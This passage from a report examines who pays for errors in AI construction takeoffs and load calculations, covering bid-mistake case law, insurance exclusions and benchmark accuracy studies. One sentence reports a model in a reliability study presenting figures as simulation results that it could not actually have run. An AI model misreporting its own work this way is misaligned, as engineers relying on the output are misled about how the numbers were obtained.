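- The bidder gives prompt notice and returns anything of value it has received.

The city argued that the company had been careless and that the bid form said bidders would not be released for errors. The court answered that not all carelessness is neglect of a legal duty, and that reasonable business people sometimes make this type of slip. It read the clause as covering only errors of judgement, such as underestimating the cost of labour. A bidder who makes an error of judgement still meant to offer the deal in its bid, but a bidder who makes a clerical error did not.

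Justice Carter dissented, arguing that the bid became binding when the city opened it, because the city did not know of the mistake at that point. He also thought the rule invited abuse, since a bidder who regrets a low price can always claim to have made a mistake, and the bidder controls nearly all the evidence.

California's public works statute now deals with some of these concerns. *Public Contract Code section 5103* requires a bidder seeking release from a bid to give detailed written notice within five working days of the bid opening and show that a mistake made the bid materially different from what it intended. The mistake must have happened in filling out the bid, not through an error of judgement or carelessness in inspecting the site or reading the plans and specifications. If the public body won't release the bidder, the bidder can sue for the money it forfeited, but a bidder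 who loses must pay the public body's costs and attorney's fee under *Public Contract Code section 5101*.

### How carelessness with AI might count

An AI error would be easiest to excuse if it resembled Kemper's. If the software measured the carpet correctly but the line disappeared when the estimator exported the quantities, the mistake is clerical, though the estimator would need records to prove it. In *Elsinore v. Kastorff* (1960), also a California Supreme Court case, the contractor could show the architect a worksheet where he had written down the plumbing price but not carried it into the total column, and the court released him. An estimator who kept only the final total from an AI tool would have much less evidence of a clerical mistake.

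A wrong scale is harder to classify. The public owner would say that the software misread the plans and that the estimator was careless not to notice. The contractor would reply that a wrong setting is a mechanical slip, no different from a misplaced decimal point. The owner probably has the better argument under section 5103, because comparing one measured wall with its written dimension takes a minute.

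Courts applying the older principles may be more forgiving. In the California Court of Appeal's *White v. Berrenda Mesa Water Dist.* (1970), a contractor bid to excavate 230,000 cubic yards after estimating that 7% of it was hard rock, when the true share was nearly half. The contractor's son had relied on a soil report that showed the works ending about 100 feet from a test hole, while the controlling drawings put the end at least 400 feet away, beyond a hill of rock. The court called this a mixed mistake of fact and judgement, since the contractor had used judgement to estimate the rock but had the wrong facts about where to dig. It found only ordinary negligence, which did not amount to neglect of a legal duty.

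A wrong-scale takeoff looks similar, because the estimator uses sound methods on wrong dimensions. The California Court of Appeal also discussed a federal case from Connecticut in which a bidder had misread the specifications. The judge in that case said the distinction between arithmetical errors and misreadings "seems artificial", since the bidder is somewhat negligent either way and the owner knows about the mistake. That reasoning would help a contractor whose software misread a drawing.

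California courts have described gross negligence as the lack of "even scant care". By that standard, an estimator who spot-checked several sheets and missed the one with the error would clearly not be grossly negligent, but one who submitted the software's total without opening the takeoff might be. If the firm knew the tool often misjudged façades and decided checking wasn't worth the time, an owner could call the resulting shortfall an error of judgement, because the firm had chosen to take that risk.

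Small errors get no relief under any of these approaches. Kemper's missing item was over a quarter of the intended bid, while a $21,000 shortfall on a $1 million bid is about 2%. According to the textbook chapter *Mistakes in Bids*, relief requires a significant difference in the total price. The bidder normally cannot keep the job at a corrected price either, since California's *Public Contract Code Section 5101* (2018) bars any change to a bid because of a mistake. Contractors who use AI takeoffs will therefore pay for most ordinary errors themselves.

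The loss can shift to the owner if the drawing was wrong. In *L.A. Unified Sch. Dist. v. Great American Ins. Co.* (2010), the California Supreme Court restated an old rule that protects a contractor who bids too low after reasonably relying on a public body's incorrect plans. If the architect printed the wrong scale on the drawing and the software used it, the contractor would have a claim for the extra cost, though the owner might argue that a reasonable estimator would have noticed that the scale conflicted with the written dimensions.

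### When a subcontractor makes the mistake

General contractors build their bids from prices that subcontractors send in, often on the last day. In the California Supreme Court case *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958), Star Paving telephoned a price of $7,131.60 for a school job. Drennan, the general contractor, used it in a total bid of $317,385 and won. The next morning Star Paving said it had made a mistake, and it later refused to do the work for less than $15,000. Drennan hired another company for $10,948.60 and recovered the difference of $3,817 from Star Paving.

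The court held that the paving company could not withdraw its bid. The company had expected and wanted Drennan to use its price, and Drennan was now bound by his own bid. Unlike the city in Kemper, which learned of the error before accepting, Drennan had no reason to suspect one. Paving bids in that area usually varied by 160% between highest and lowest, so a low price did not look odd.

A subcontractor that prices its work from an unchecked AI takeoff takes the same risk. The outcome could change if the general contractor had reason to know of the error, because relying on the price would then be unreasonable. If a general contractor's bid-comparison software warns that a price is improbably low, that warning may weaken the contractor's claim to have relied on the price.

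The California Supreme Court also mentioned *Biakanja* and suggested that a subcontractor might have a duty to prepare its price with reasonable care. It didn't decide whether breaking that duty would support a separate negligence claim, because Drennan had already won on the paving company's implied promise to keep its price open.

### Suing the software company

The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) is probably the closest precedent for a faulty AI takeoff. Mortenson, a national contractor, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for a medical centre in Seattle in December 1993. On the day of the bid, the program showed the same error message 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then learned its price was about $1.95 million too low.

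An internal Timberline memo from the previous May described a bug that appeared under four unusual conditions, and the company sent a newer version to some of the customers who ran into it. Its lead programmer later accepted that those conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message. But Timberline's licence excluded lost profits and other consequential losses, and capped its total liability at the licence fee Mortenson had paid. Mortenson argued that it had never seen these terms. The court held that the licence was part of the contract, that Mortenson had agreed to it by using the program, and that the cap applied.

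*Mortenson* binds only courts in Washington state, and the outcome of other cases depends on the contract's wording and local law. The case is still a good reason to read the liability clause before buying an AI tool. The RICS standard requires firms to ask about supplier liability, and if the cap is one year's subscription, the firm carries nearly all the risk itself.

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely English courts are to hold its developer liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. This would help someone injured by a structure that an AI agent had largely designed. It would help the engineer less, because the engineer has usually accepted the developer's terms and still had a duty to check the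 design.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and they can't use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a program in use before then stays under the old rules.

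The European Union's new directive on defective products excludes most losses from a bad estimate. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that only natural persons can claim, so a construction company cannot. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or damage to property used only for professional purposes.

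If defective design software caused a floor to collapse, an injured visitor could claim compensation from the software's maker for the injury and for a broken personal phone. The visitor would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the collapse, although a court can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A contractor who bid too low because of defective takeoff software would get nothing under these rules, and neither would an owner who paid to strengthen a floor before it could collapse.

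### What the insurers have done so far

An engineer's professional liability policy covers damage caused by negligent professional work, along with the cost of defending a claim. A commercial general liability policy covers bodily injury and property damage from the firm's general operations. Most news about AI exclusions concerns general liability, but a wrong load calculation mainly falls under the professional policy.

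NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports the 2025 results of an annual survey of insurers that sell professional liability cover to design firms, conducted by NSPE, the American Institute of Architects (AIA) and the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC). Most underwriters had not made AI part of their criteria for accepting a firm or setting its premium, but they had begun to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work. The insurers saw firms experimenting with AI, mainly for drafting, research and preliminary analysis, and expected licensed professionals to check its output as they would an intern's work. Nearly all the insurers called the market stable and competitive.

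The survey records what insurers said about their practice, not the wording of their policies, and it predates the newest exclusions. Lockton's *Architects & engineers professional liability*, a 2026 market note, also reports stable policy terms and closer scrutiny of AI controls. Lockton brokers this insurance, so its note is weaker evidence than actual policies would be.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk company that writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer Berkley had introduced a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for directors and officers, fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions policies. Errors and omissions policies include professional liability.

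| Exclusion | Policy it modifies | What it removes | Shown on a design firm's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage and advertising injury from generative AI | No |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI | No |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Injury and property damage from generative AI | No |
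| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims arising from any use of AI | No |

The last column reflects how little anyone has published about actual use. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer for policyholders said more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but the Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. NSPE's directory of insurers lists Berkley's design-professional business, which shows that it sells to engineers, but the listing doesn't show whether it attaches the exclusion to their policies.

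The ISO exclusions would make little difference to the owner's claim over the lobby floor or to a contractor's loss from a low bid, because a general liability policy would not normally cover such financial losses anyway. The exclusions matter more to a contractor who uses a chatbot to design temporary supports that collapse on a worker or a parked car.

Berkley's exclusion would be far more serious for an engineer. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Takeoff software that recognises doors would fit that definition, though it might not count as generative AI under the ISO forms. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also covers a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI. An engineer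 who never used AI could lose cover by relying on a subconsultant's AI-generated loads.

Policyholder Pulse, which takes the policyholder's side, argues that courts would read such wording narrowly, because they interpret exclusions against the insurer and may refuse to let an exclusion remove the cover that the customer paid for. If one part of a lawsuit falls outside the exclusion, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* points out that the way the owner words the claim also matters. An owner who accuses the engineer of choosing the wrong live load may never mention AI, and the engineer could say that the claim arises from a failure to check the plans. The insurer would answer that the wrong load came from the AI. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome would depend on how broadly a court reads "arising out of".

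Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whatever the date of the work. An engineer could therefore have full cover when sealing an AI-assisted calculation in 2026, but lose it if the insurer adds an exclusion before the owner makes a claim. NSPE reports that complex claims once took around 18 months to resolve and can now take three to five years, so it may be a long time before there is clear evidence of how insurers treat AI errors.

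### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

No court appears to have published a decision on who pays for errors in an AI-generated takeoff or load estimate. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* noted in July 2026 that few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts. A couple of people interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute said that litigation over AI-assisted engineering was beginning to evolve, but they cited no judgment. Lawyers therefore must argue from general principles about what the standard of care will require.

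Some expect the standard of care to require AI. Under the UKJT's statement, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the test would be whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used AI in that context. That would depend on professional guidance and expert evidence about what competent colleagues do. If most engineers come to run a cheap AI check that compares every live load with the room names on the plan, an engineer who skips it and misses an error in the lobby's live load will have trouble explaining why. Participants in the ACEC Research Institute study also expected lawyers to ask why a firm had not used AI-assisted review.

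The main objection is that the standard follows ordinary practice, which is still uneven. Hughes-Williams and Brain point to differences in adoption, resources and support across the professions. A small firm may also have good reasons to avoid a tool, such as a client who won't allow drawings to leave the office.

Written rules already support the argument that unchecked use is negligent. Professional bodies tell their members to verify AI outputs, and Cusack and Everett (2025) note in *A new era for surveyors* that the RICS standard will count in legal proceedings. A surveyor who skipped the required dip samples would give the client evidence of a breach. But checking can't mean repeating every calculation. Engineers have trusted established structural software for decades without redoing its arithmetic by hand, and they could fairly ask to treat an AI tool with a long record of accurate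 results the same way.

These arguments are compatible, because a court could find one engineer negligent for leaving out an AI check and another negligent for relying on AI alone. For now, the engineer who relies on AI alone faces more legal risk. The owner's lawyer can cite published professional rules that require checking, while a lawyer arguing that an engineer should have used AI would need expert witnesses to testify that most competent engineers already do.

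## How accurate AI takeoffs and load calculations are

How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how often AI estimates are wrong and what kinds of mistakes they contain. In published tests, AI tools count labelled objects well, usually measure areas to within several per cent, and calculate very reliably once they have the right inputs and a program to run. Most of their serious mistakes come earlier, when they read a drawing or set up the problem. The exact error rates are less certain than they look, because researchers measure them against human answers that also contain mistakes.

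### Togal AI against a contractor's takeoff

Sadeh and colleagues measured the Utica University building with Togal AI and compared the results with the general contractor's bid takeoff. The comparison covers 29 line items: 15 areas, 13 counts and one length. The Togal figures include the user's corrections, and the paper gives no figures for the software's unaided output.

| Item | Contractor | Togal AI | Deviation |
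|---|---|---|---|
| Metal siding A (sq ft) | 4,057 | 3,988 | −1.7% |
| Metal siding B (sq ft) | 438 | 431 | −1.5% |
| Glass and aluminium (sq ft) | 1,943 | 1,964 | +1.1% |
| Stone (sq ft) | 520 | 589 | +13.4% |
| Brick (sq ft) | 3,008 | 3,096 | +2.9% |
| Epoxy concrete floor (sq ft) | 8,088 | 7,977 | −1.4% |
| Carpet (sq ft) | 5,399 | 5,173 | −4.2% |
| Vinyl tile (sq ft) | 752 | 726 | −3.5% |
| Concrete floor (sq ft) | 294 | 270 | −8.1% |
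| Walk-off mat (sq ft) | 84 | 83 | −1.2% |
| Ceiling tile 1 (sq ft) | 4,765 | 4,604 | −3.4% |
| Ceiling tile 2 (sq ft) | 7,021 | 6,635 | −5.5% |
| Ceiling tile 3 (sq ft) | 932 | 827 | −11.3% |
| Ceiling tile 4 (sq ft) | 621 | 562 | −9.6% |
| Painted exposed ceiling (sq ft) | 1,602 | 1,517 | −5.3% |
| Windows, ten types | 46 | 46 | 0% for every type |
| Doors, type FG | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Doors, type F | 22 | 20 | −9.1% |
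| Doors, type G | 6 | 10 | +66.7% |
| Wall base (ft) | 12,978 | 2,699 | −79.2% |

Eleven of the 13 counts match exactly, including every type of window. The other two are door counts. Togal has two fewer of type F and four more of type G, perhaps because it assigned some doors to the wrong type. An estimator who compared only the total number of doors would see 42 against 40, a 5% difference, and could miss that the order for type G was two-thirds too large.

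Sadeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of counts (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.655). This test discards exact matches, so the result depends only on the two types of door whose counts differed. Two differences are too few to reach significance, however large they are, so the p-value adds nothing to the count of 11 matches.

Togal's figure is lower than the contractor's for 12 of the 15 areas, including all ten floors and ceilings, and the difference is significant by the same test (p = 0.027). In total, Togal measured 796 square feet less ceiling and 388 square feet less floor than the contractor.

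### Were the ceilings really the most accurate?

In Sadeh and colleagues' data, Togal's average deviation, ignoring direction, was about 7.0% for ceilings, 4.1% for exteriors and 3.7% for floors. By this measure it was least accurate on ceilings, but they conclude that it was most accurate on ceilings and least accurate on exterior finishes.

The mistake comes from misreading a second test, the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all 15 area deviations from most negative to most positive and compares each group's average rank. Ceilings had the lowest average rank and exteriors the highest, and the paper treats a high rank as a large error. But the ranking keeps the plus and minus signs, so the ceiling tile at −11.3% gets rank 1 and the stone at +13.4% gets rank 15, although both are large errors. Ceilings ranked lowest because Togal's figures fell furthest below the contractor's there.

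| Finish | Average rank with signs (as published) | Average rank by size of error | Average size of error | Total area compared with contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior | 12.2 | 6.2 | 4.1% | +1.0% |
| Floor | 7.8 | 6.8 | 3.7% | −2.7% |
| Ceiling | 4.0 | 11.0 | 7.0% | −5.3% |

Running the same test on the size of the errors puts ceilings last, and the difference between the groups is no longer significant (p is about 0.18, against the published 0.015). With five items in each group, one item can also change the result. The stone accounts for most of the exterior error, and the other four exterior finishes are off by only 1.8% on average. The published test therefore supports the claim that Togal measured ceilings low relative to exteriors, but it doesn't show which finish the software measures best.

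### A human takeoff is not the right answer

The largest disagreement in the table is over wall base, the strip that runs along the foot of a wall. The contractor's takeoff lists 12,978 feet of it, and Togal's lists 2,699. Sadeh and colleagues don't discuss the gap, and they left wall base out of their tests by unit of measurement because it was the only item measured by length.

The contractor's figure looks like the wrong one. A square room with sides of *s* feet has a perimeter of 4*s* and an area of *s*², so it needs 4/*s* feet of base per square foot of floor. Over 16,000 square feet, the contractor's figure works out to 0.81 feet per square foot, which would require the whole building to be filled with rooms about 5 feet across. Togal's figure implies rooms about 24 feet across, which is much more believable for classrooms, laboratories and an auditorium. This is an inference from the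 size of the building, and only the drawings could settle it. The contractor's figure may contain a stray digit. Without its leading 1, it would be 2,978 feet, and Togal's figure would be 9% lower than that.

The wall base line also affects the paper's main result. In the test on all 29 items, Togal's quantities run low overall, with p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Without the wall base, p rises to about 0.08, above the threshold. The finding for areas alone doesn't depend on the wall base.

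Some of the smaller gaps may come from the contractor and the software drawing room boundaries in different places, rather than from an error by either. Suppose the contractor measures a 20-by-30-foot room as 600 square feet, and the software draws its boundary 3 inches further in on every side. The software gets 19.5 × 29.5 = 575 square feet, which is 4% less. A 10-by-10-foot room would lose nearly 10%. This could explain why every floor and ceiling came out low, and why two of the smaller ceiling lines came out lowest. An estimator who knew about the difference could correct for it, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

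Another comparison, *Togal.AI vs On-Screen Takeoff* by Marulanda, Lines and colleagues, has a more serious problem with its reference. University researchers carried out the study in March 2025, and Togal hosts it on its website. A single first-time user measured floor plans of a fire station and a hotel with Togal and with On-Screen Takeoff, a conventional program in which the user traces each element. The study's list of raw errors is useful. Togal treated planters, exterior steps and part of an outdoor pool as walls, and it counted some windows as doors. On scanned drawings, it sometimes failed to find the scale and mistook dimension lines for construction.

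After manual corrections, almost all of Togal's quantities were within 5% of the conventional takeoff, mostly because the user had corrected every quantity that differed by 5% or more. The user also changed the conventional takeoff where Togal's tracing looked better. This may well have made both takeoffs more accurate, but neither could then serve as an independent test of the other.

### Takeoffs by newer models

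In *Handoff-H1*, Chicelli, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on ten sets of house plans. They work for Handoff, which sells the takeoff system that ranked first in the test, but they describe their method in detail and have published the scoring software. Each system received only the PDF drawings and had to list the main materials for nine trades, such as framing, roofing and plumbing. The reference takeoffs contain 1,348 such items.

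Handoff paid professional estimators with at least five years' experience to measure each set. Its own construction experts then reviewed and corrected the takeoffs by hand until at least two of them and two independent estimators accepted each one. A language model, GPT-5.5, matched each system's items to this reference. Coverage is the share of reference items that a system found. Precision is the share of found items whose quantity was within 25% of the reference. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the share of reference items that a system both found and measured to within 25%.

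| Who or what did the takeoff | Coverage | Precision | Found and within 25% (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 86.1% | 78.8% | 68% |
| Independent estimators | 65.5% | 87.9% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 52.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 | 72.3% | 51.3% | 37% |

The general-purpose models found more items than the estimators but got the quantity badly wrong on nearly half of them. The estimators measured well but left out framing members, reinforcing bars and other items that appear only in detail drawings. A reviewer should therefore worry most about quantities in a general-purpose model's takeoff and look first for missing items in a colleague's.

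The 25% tolerance is very generous for pricing. For the Utica carpet, anything from about 4,050 to 6,750 square feet would pass. So would all 15 of Togal's areas, but not its type G doors. Chicelli and colleagues say they chose 25% because professionals who remeasure their own work commonly differ by up to 10%. They give no data for this, but if it is true, a single human takeoff isn't precise enough to show whether an AI area is off by 3% or 6%. A consistent shift across many items is easier to detect, since ordinary measuring errors should be high on some items and low on others.

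The comparison with people also needs some caution. An item with the wrong specification counts as missing, so the estimators' coverage of 65.5% doesn't mean they overlooked a third of each house. An estimator who lists ordinary half-inch drywall where the reference has moisture-resistant board gets no credit for the line. Handoff's staff helped decide which specification was right, and the company's experts curate the knowledge base that its product uses. That may give Handoff-H1 an advantage on coverage. But the reference was developed from estimators' own takeoffs, which may inflate their precision.

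The results by trade fit the idea that counting is easier than tracing a boundary. On a combined score of coverage and precision, Fable 5 scored 90 for plumbing, where the main task is counting fixtures, and the estimators scored 89. For siding, the estimators scored 82, Handoff-H1 65 and Fable 5 51. So Sadeh and colleagues may be right that façades are difficult for AI, even though their own figures don't show it.

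Counting is easy only if the software recognizes the symbols and matches objects that appear on more than one drawing. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models available by January 2026 on 120 floor plans. The models often counted the doors or windows exactly right on only 40 to 55% of plans, although the best read text with up to 95% accuracy. Chicelli and colleagues found that Bluebeam Max, an assistant that runs on Claude inside a popular drawing program, counted doors twice when they appeared on several sheets. When they asked it for a complete takeoff, it refused or requested the missing dimensions, which is a much safer failure for a reviewer than an invented quantity.

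### From beam exercises to solvers

Early tests of load calculation used simple textbook exercises. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, how much force each support of a 10-metre beam must provide. Solving this takes two equations, one balancing the upward and downward forces and the other balancing their turning effects. They moved the load along the beam in one-metre steps and asked the question 500 times at each position.

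On beams with a support at each end, the model was right 87.1% of the time for a single point load and 93.6% for a short distributed load. With two loads, accuracy fell to 75.8% and 73.1%. It did much worse on beams whose second support stood at the middle, leaving half the beam overhanging. With a point load on the overhang and another load along the whole beam, it was right less than 10% of the time in the worst case. In one wrong answer, the model split a load equally between the supports even though the load was directly over one of them. In another it made an algebra error, and in a third it calculated the right force but reported it as acting downward.

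The researchers then had the model write a short program for OpenSeesPy, a structural analysis library, instead of giving the answer directly. They gave it instructions and worked examples, then ran the program it wrote. With this method, the same model was right more than 99% of the time on every type of beam. The worked examples mattered as much as the solver. Without a complete example in the instructions, the model failed every run of three further problems, mostly because its programs had parts missing or out of order.

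The few remaining mistakes were input errors. The model sometimes added a support at the free end of an overhanging beam, or applied a load from 0 to 2 metres when it should have run from 1 to 2. The load error doubles the total load, and the support error can be worse. For example, if a beam has supports at its left end and middle and carries 10 kilonewtons at its free right end, the middle support must push up with 20 kilonewtons and the left one must hold the beam down with 10. If the model adds a support under the load, the solver correctly calculates from that input a force of 10 kilonewtons there and none at the real supports. An engineer who compared the supports in the program with those on the drawing would find the mistake at once.

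These scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. So are the earlier results that *Investigating the Potential of Large Language Model-Based Router Multi-Agent Architectures* (Youwai, Phim and colleagues, 2025) surveys. In one of them, a 2024 test, GPT-4 answered 28.9% of 391 geotechnical textbook questions correctly, and 67% with tailored instructions. The paper's own system for designing foundations, which sends each problem to a specialized agent, scored 95% on shallow foundations and about 91% on piles. The change in the kind of error has outlasted all of these scores. Once a solver does the arithmetic, most remaining mistakes are in the description of the structure.

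### Whole frames

Modeling a building frame takes many more steps than modeling a beam, so there are more places for a description to go wrong. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, divided the work among seven agents. One extracts the dimensions, supports and loads from a written description, and another plans the order of assembly. Two more define the joints and members, another assigns the loads, and the last two write the program for the solver. Ordinary code checks for problems such as duplicate joints or members that connect to nothing, and returns the work if it finds any.

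The multi-agent system was right 99% of the time on average when tested ten times on each of 20 flat frames with up to five bays. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was right 37% of the time, and GPT-4o never produced a correct program. On three larger frames, the biggest with ten bays and up to ten storeys, the multi-agent system scored 90%, 100% and 80%. Small mistakes can still grow as a structure gets bigger.

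Accuracy also depended on combining two open models, one for reasoning and one for translating the results into code. With a single model for everything, average accuracy fell to between 69% and 90%. In one failed run, the storeys were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres high, so the top three floors should have been at 12, 14 and 15 metres. The agent put them at 13, 16 and 18. In another, an agent left the floor load off one beam. The solver would run with either mistake, give no warning, and produce results that looked complete.

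Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, extended the approach to ten three-dimensional frames. They counted a run as correct only if every response they monitored was within 1% of the result from a model they had built by hand. Their system was correct in 90% of runs, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used on their own, were never correct.

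Those zeros are a weaker measure of engineering ability than they seem, because the models had to write a complete input file for SAP2000, a commercial analysis program that rejects a file if a table name is slightly wrong. SAP2000 could import only 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. Many failures were therefore obvious and harmless, since an engineer can't seal results from a file that won't load. The files that did load also contained modeling errors, such as missing beams, and GPT-5.4 once extended a floor opening across the full width of the building. The multi-agent system's failures were harder to see, as it sometimes gave columns the properties of beams or left out a load.

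Choosing the wrong method can also make a correct solver give a wrong answer. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, had AI agents estimate the probability that a structural component would fail. Across 20 problems, the median error was 3.8% when the agents ran a solver and 76.6% when a small model answered directly. In one direct answer, the model presented its figures as simulation results, although it could not run simulations.

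For a bridge girder, however, the agents chose a quick approximation that doesn't suit strongly curved problems. The solver ran properly but gave a failure probability of about 0.12%, when the true figure was about 2.3%, or about 19 times as high. The system offers a more accurate follow-up calculation after an approximation like this, but the user has to know when to accept it.

### A finished model is not a correct one

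*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 well-specified structural problems and separated the stages at which this kind of work fails. Each run had to produce a structural model that matched a reference part by part, give the right numerical results and pass every other check.

With only general instructions, the AI produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but the structure matched the reference in 25.0% of runs, and 22.0% passed the whole test. About three in four completed models were therefore wrong, so completing a model was poor evidence that it was correct. With specialized instructions and checks for each type of structure, 82.9% of runs passed. Some of that improvement may come from telling the AI what format and level of detail the test expected, since the two set-ups differed in several ways.

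The models are also inconsistent, which is a problem for someone who signs the result. Each model tried each problem three times. Under the specialized set-up, 82.9% of single attempts succeeded, but all three attempts succeeded in only 67.3% of cases. One correct answer on a familiar frame is therefore weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it seems.

Drawings made the task harder. When the models had to rebuild a structure from an image or a CAD file, 53.2% of runs passed, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.7%. The models identified the type of structure about 80% of the time, but often got supports, loads or connections wrong. They were much better at noticing missing or contradictory information in a separate set of written problems, where they asked for clarification when they should in about 96% of cases.

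### What the newest models can calculate

Newer models can do far harder calculations than a floor beam requires. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. The problems extend known methods to new cases and have definite numerical answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without web access, and GPT-6 Astra also solved 46 without it. Each model was run only once in each condition, so the small differences between scores mean little, but it is clear that both models can solve most of these problems.

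An engineer can reasonably expect a leading model with tools to calculate 1.2D + 1.6L correctly, but not necessarily to use the correct D and L. Opus 5.5 got one problem wrong because it took starting values from a related paper instead of the question. Two weaker models copied formulas that hold in five dimensions into a problem about four. The equivalent error in a structural calculation is using the live load from a similar project.

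*PHYRD* (2026), a test in which models reproduce and extend published physics research, shows the same split between calculating and understanding. Across 209 pairs of answers, giving the models tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. Better tools can therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but increase the share that are conceptual, which a checker won't find by redoing the arithmetic.

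### When the answer key is wrong

TheoPhysEval at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as wrong because the original solutions contained subtle errors. The researchers found these errors when they went back to the specialists who had written the problems, and the specialists corrected them. The specialists had chosen problems in their own fields and had every reason to take care, but Astra was still more reliable than they were on those questions.

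Other physics tests have had much worse answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examines a set of 230 expert-written questions. An audit of 98 questions where the grading had rejected the model's answer traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the test and 8 to the model. After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. In a second set, on materials physics, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors.

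The same could easily happen with construction estimates. If a contractor treats an old takeoff as correct, every item that the AI got right and the estimator got wrong will count as an AI error. The Utica wall base may be one such item. A firm that tests a tool on past projects should therefore have someone remeasure the items where the two figures differ, without knowing which figure came from the software.

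Remeasuring only the items where the human and AI figures disagree introduces its own bias, because it can reveal a mistake in either figure but never one they share. This hardly matters in TheoPhysEval, since two wrong calculations are very unlikely to produce the same long number. Shared mistakes are more plausible in building work, where an estimator and a program can both use a wrong scale printed on a sheet, or both miss a room that appears only on a revised drawing. Remeasuring some of the items that agree would help catch these mistakes, but only if the person checks a separate source, such as the written dimensions or the building itself.

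### The loads that nobody has tested

The structural tests do not require the AI to choose a live load, the step that caused trouble in the office lobby. Liu and colleagues gave the model every load in the question, and Geng and colleagues specified 10 kilonewtons per square metre on every floor of their three-dimensional frames. These tests measure whether an AI can apply a given load to a structure, but not whether it can recognize a lobby on a plan and choose 100 pounds per square foot instead of 50. A 99% score on such problems therefore does not measure how often the AI will choose the right live load.

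Public tests of AI on complete cooling or electrical load calculations are hard to find. Much of the research on AI in heating and cooling deals with equipment that is already running. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) describes a project where extra training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at detecting faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%. That is a good result for maintenance, but fault detection relies on sensor readings from an existing system. A designer has to estimate the load before the system exists, using drawings and assumptions about how people will use the rooms.

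*BEMEval-Doc2Schema* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether language models can extract the data for an energy simulation from building documents. One of its buildings is a single-storey house of 1,539 square feet that has 270 square feet of single-glazed windows, with 90 on the north side, 90 on the south, and 45 each on the east and west. If a model swapped the south and west windows, the house would have twice as much glass facing the afternoon sun, which matters for cooling. A checker who compared only the total window area would miss the error, because the total would still be 270 square feet.

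Electrical estimates depend on similar choices. For the ten ovens described earlier, the multiplication is easy, but the result is only right if 0.6 is the right demand factor for that kitchen. A useful test would give an AI the architect's plans and equipment lists without any loads or factors, then score each value it chose separately from the final answer. Engineering firms could build such a test from the sealed calculations they already have, provided they treat those as a second opinion rather than as the correct answers.

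## How much a sample can prove

Pullinger and Rowlands require dip samples but don't say how large they should be. A firm can calculate the sample size once it has decided what counts as an error and how many errors it can tolerate. A modest sample is good evidence that errors are not widespread, but very poor evidence about any single line the reviewer did not check.

The error rate depends heavily on how an error is defined. In the 29-line Utica takeoff by Sadeh and colleagues, four of Togal's quantities differ from the contractor's by more than 10%, nine by more than 5% and 18 by more than 1%, which gives error rates of 14%, 31% and 62%. If the contractor's figures are correct (the one for wall base probably isn't), the four errors at the 10% tolerance are the stone, one type of ceiling tile, the type G doors and the wall base.

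### Checking five lines out of 29

Suppose a reviewer picks five of the 29 lines at random. There are C(29,5) = 118,755 ways to choose five lines from 29, and C(25,5) = 53,130 of them contain only lines without an error. The chance of missing all four errors is

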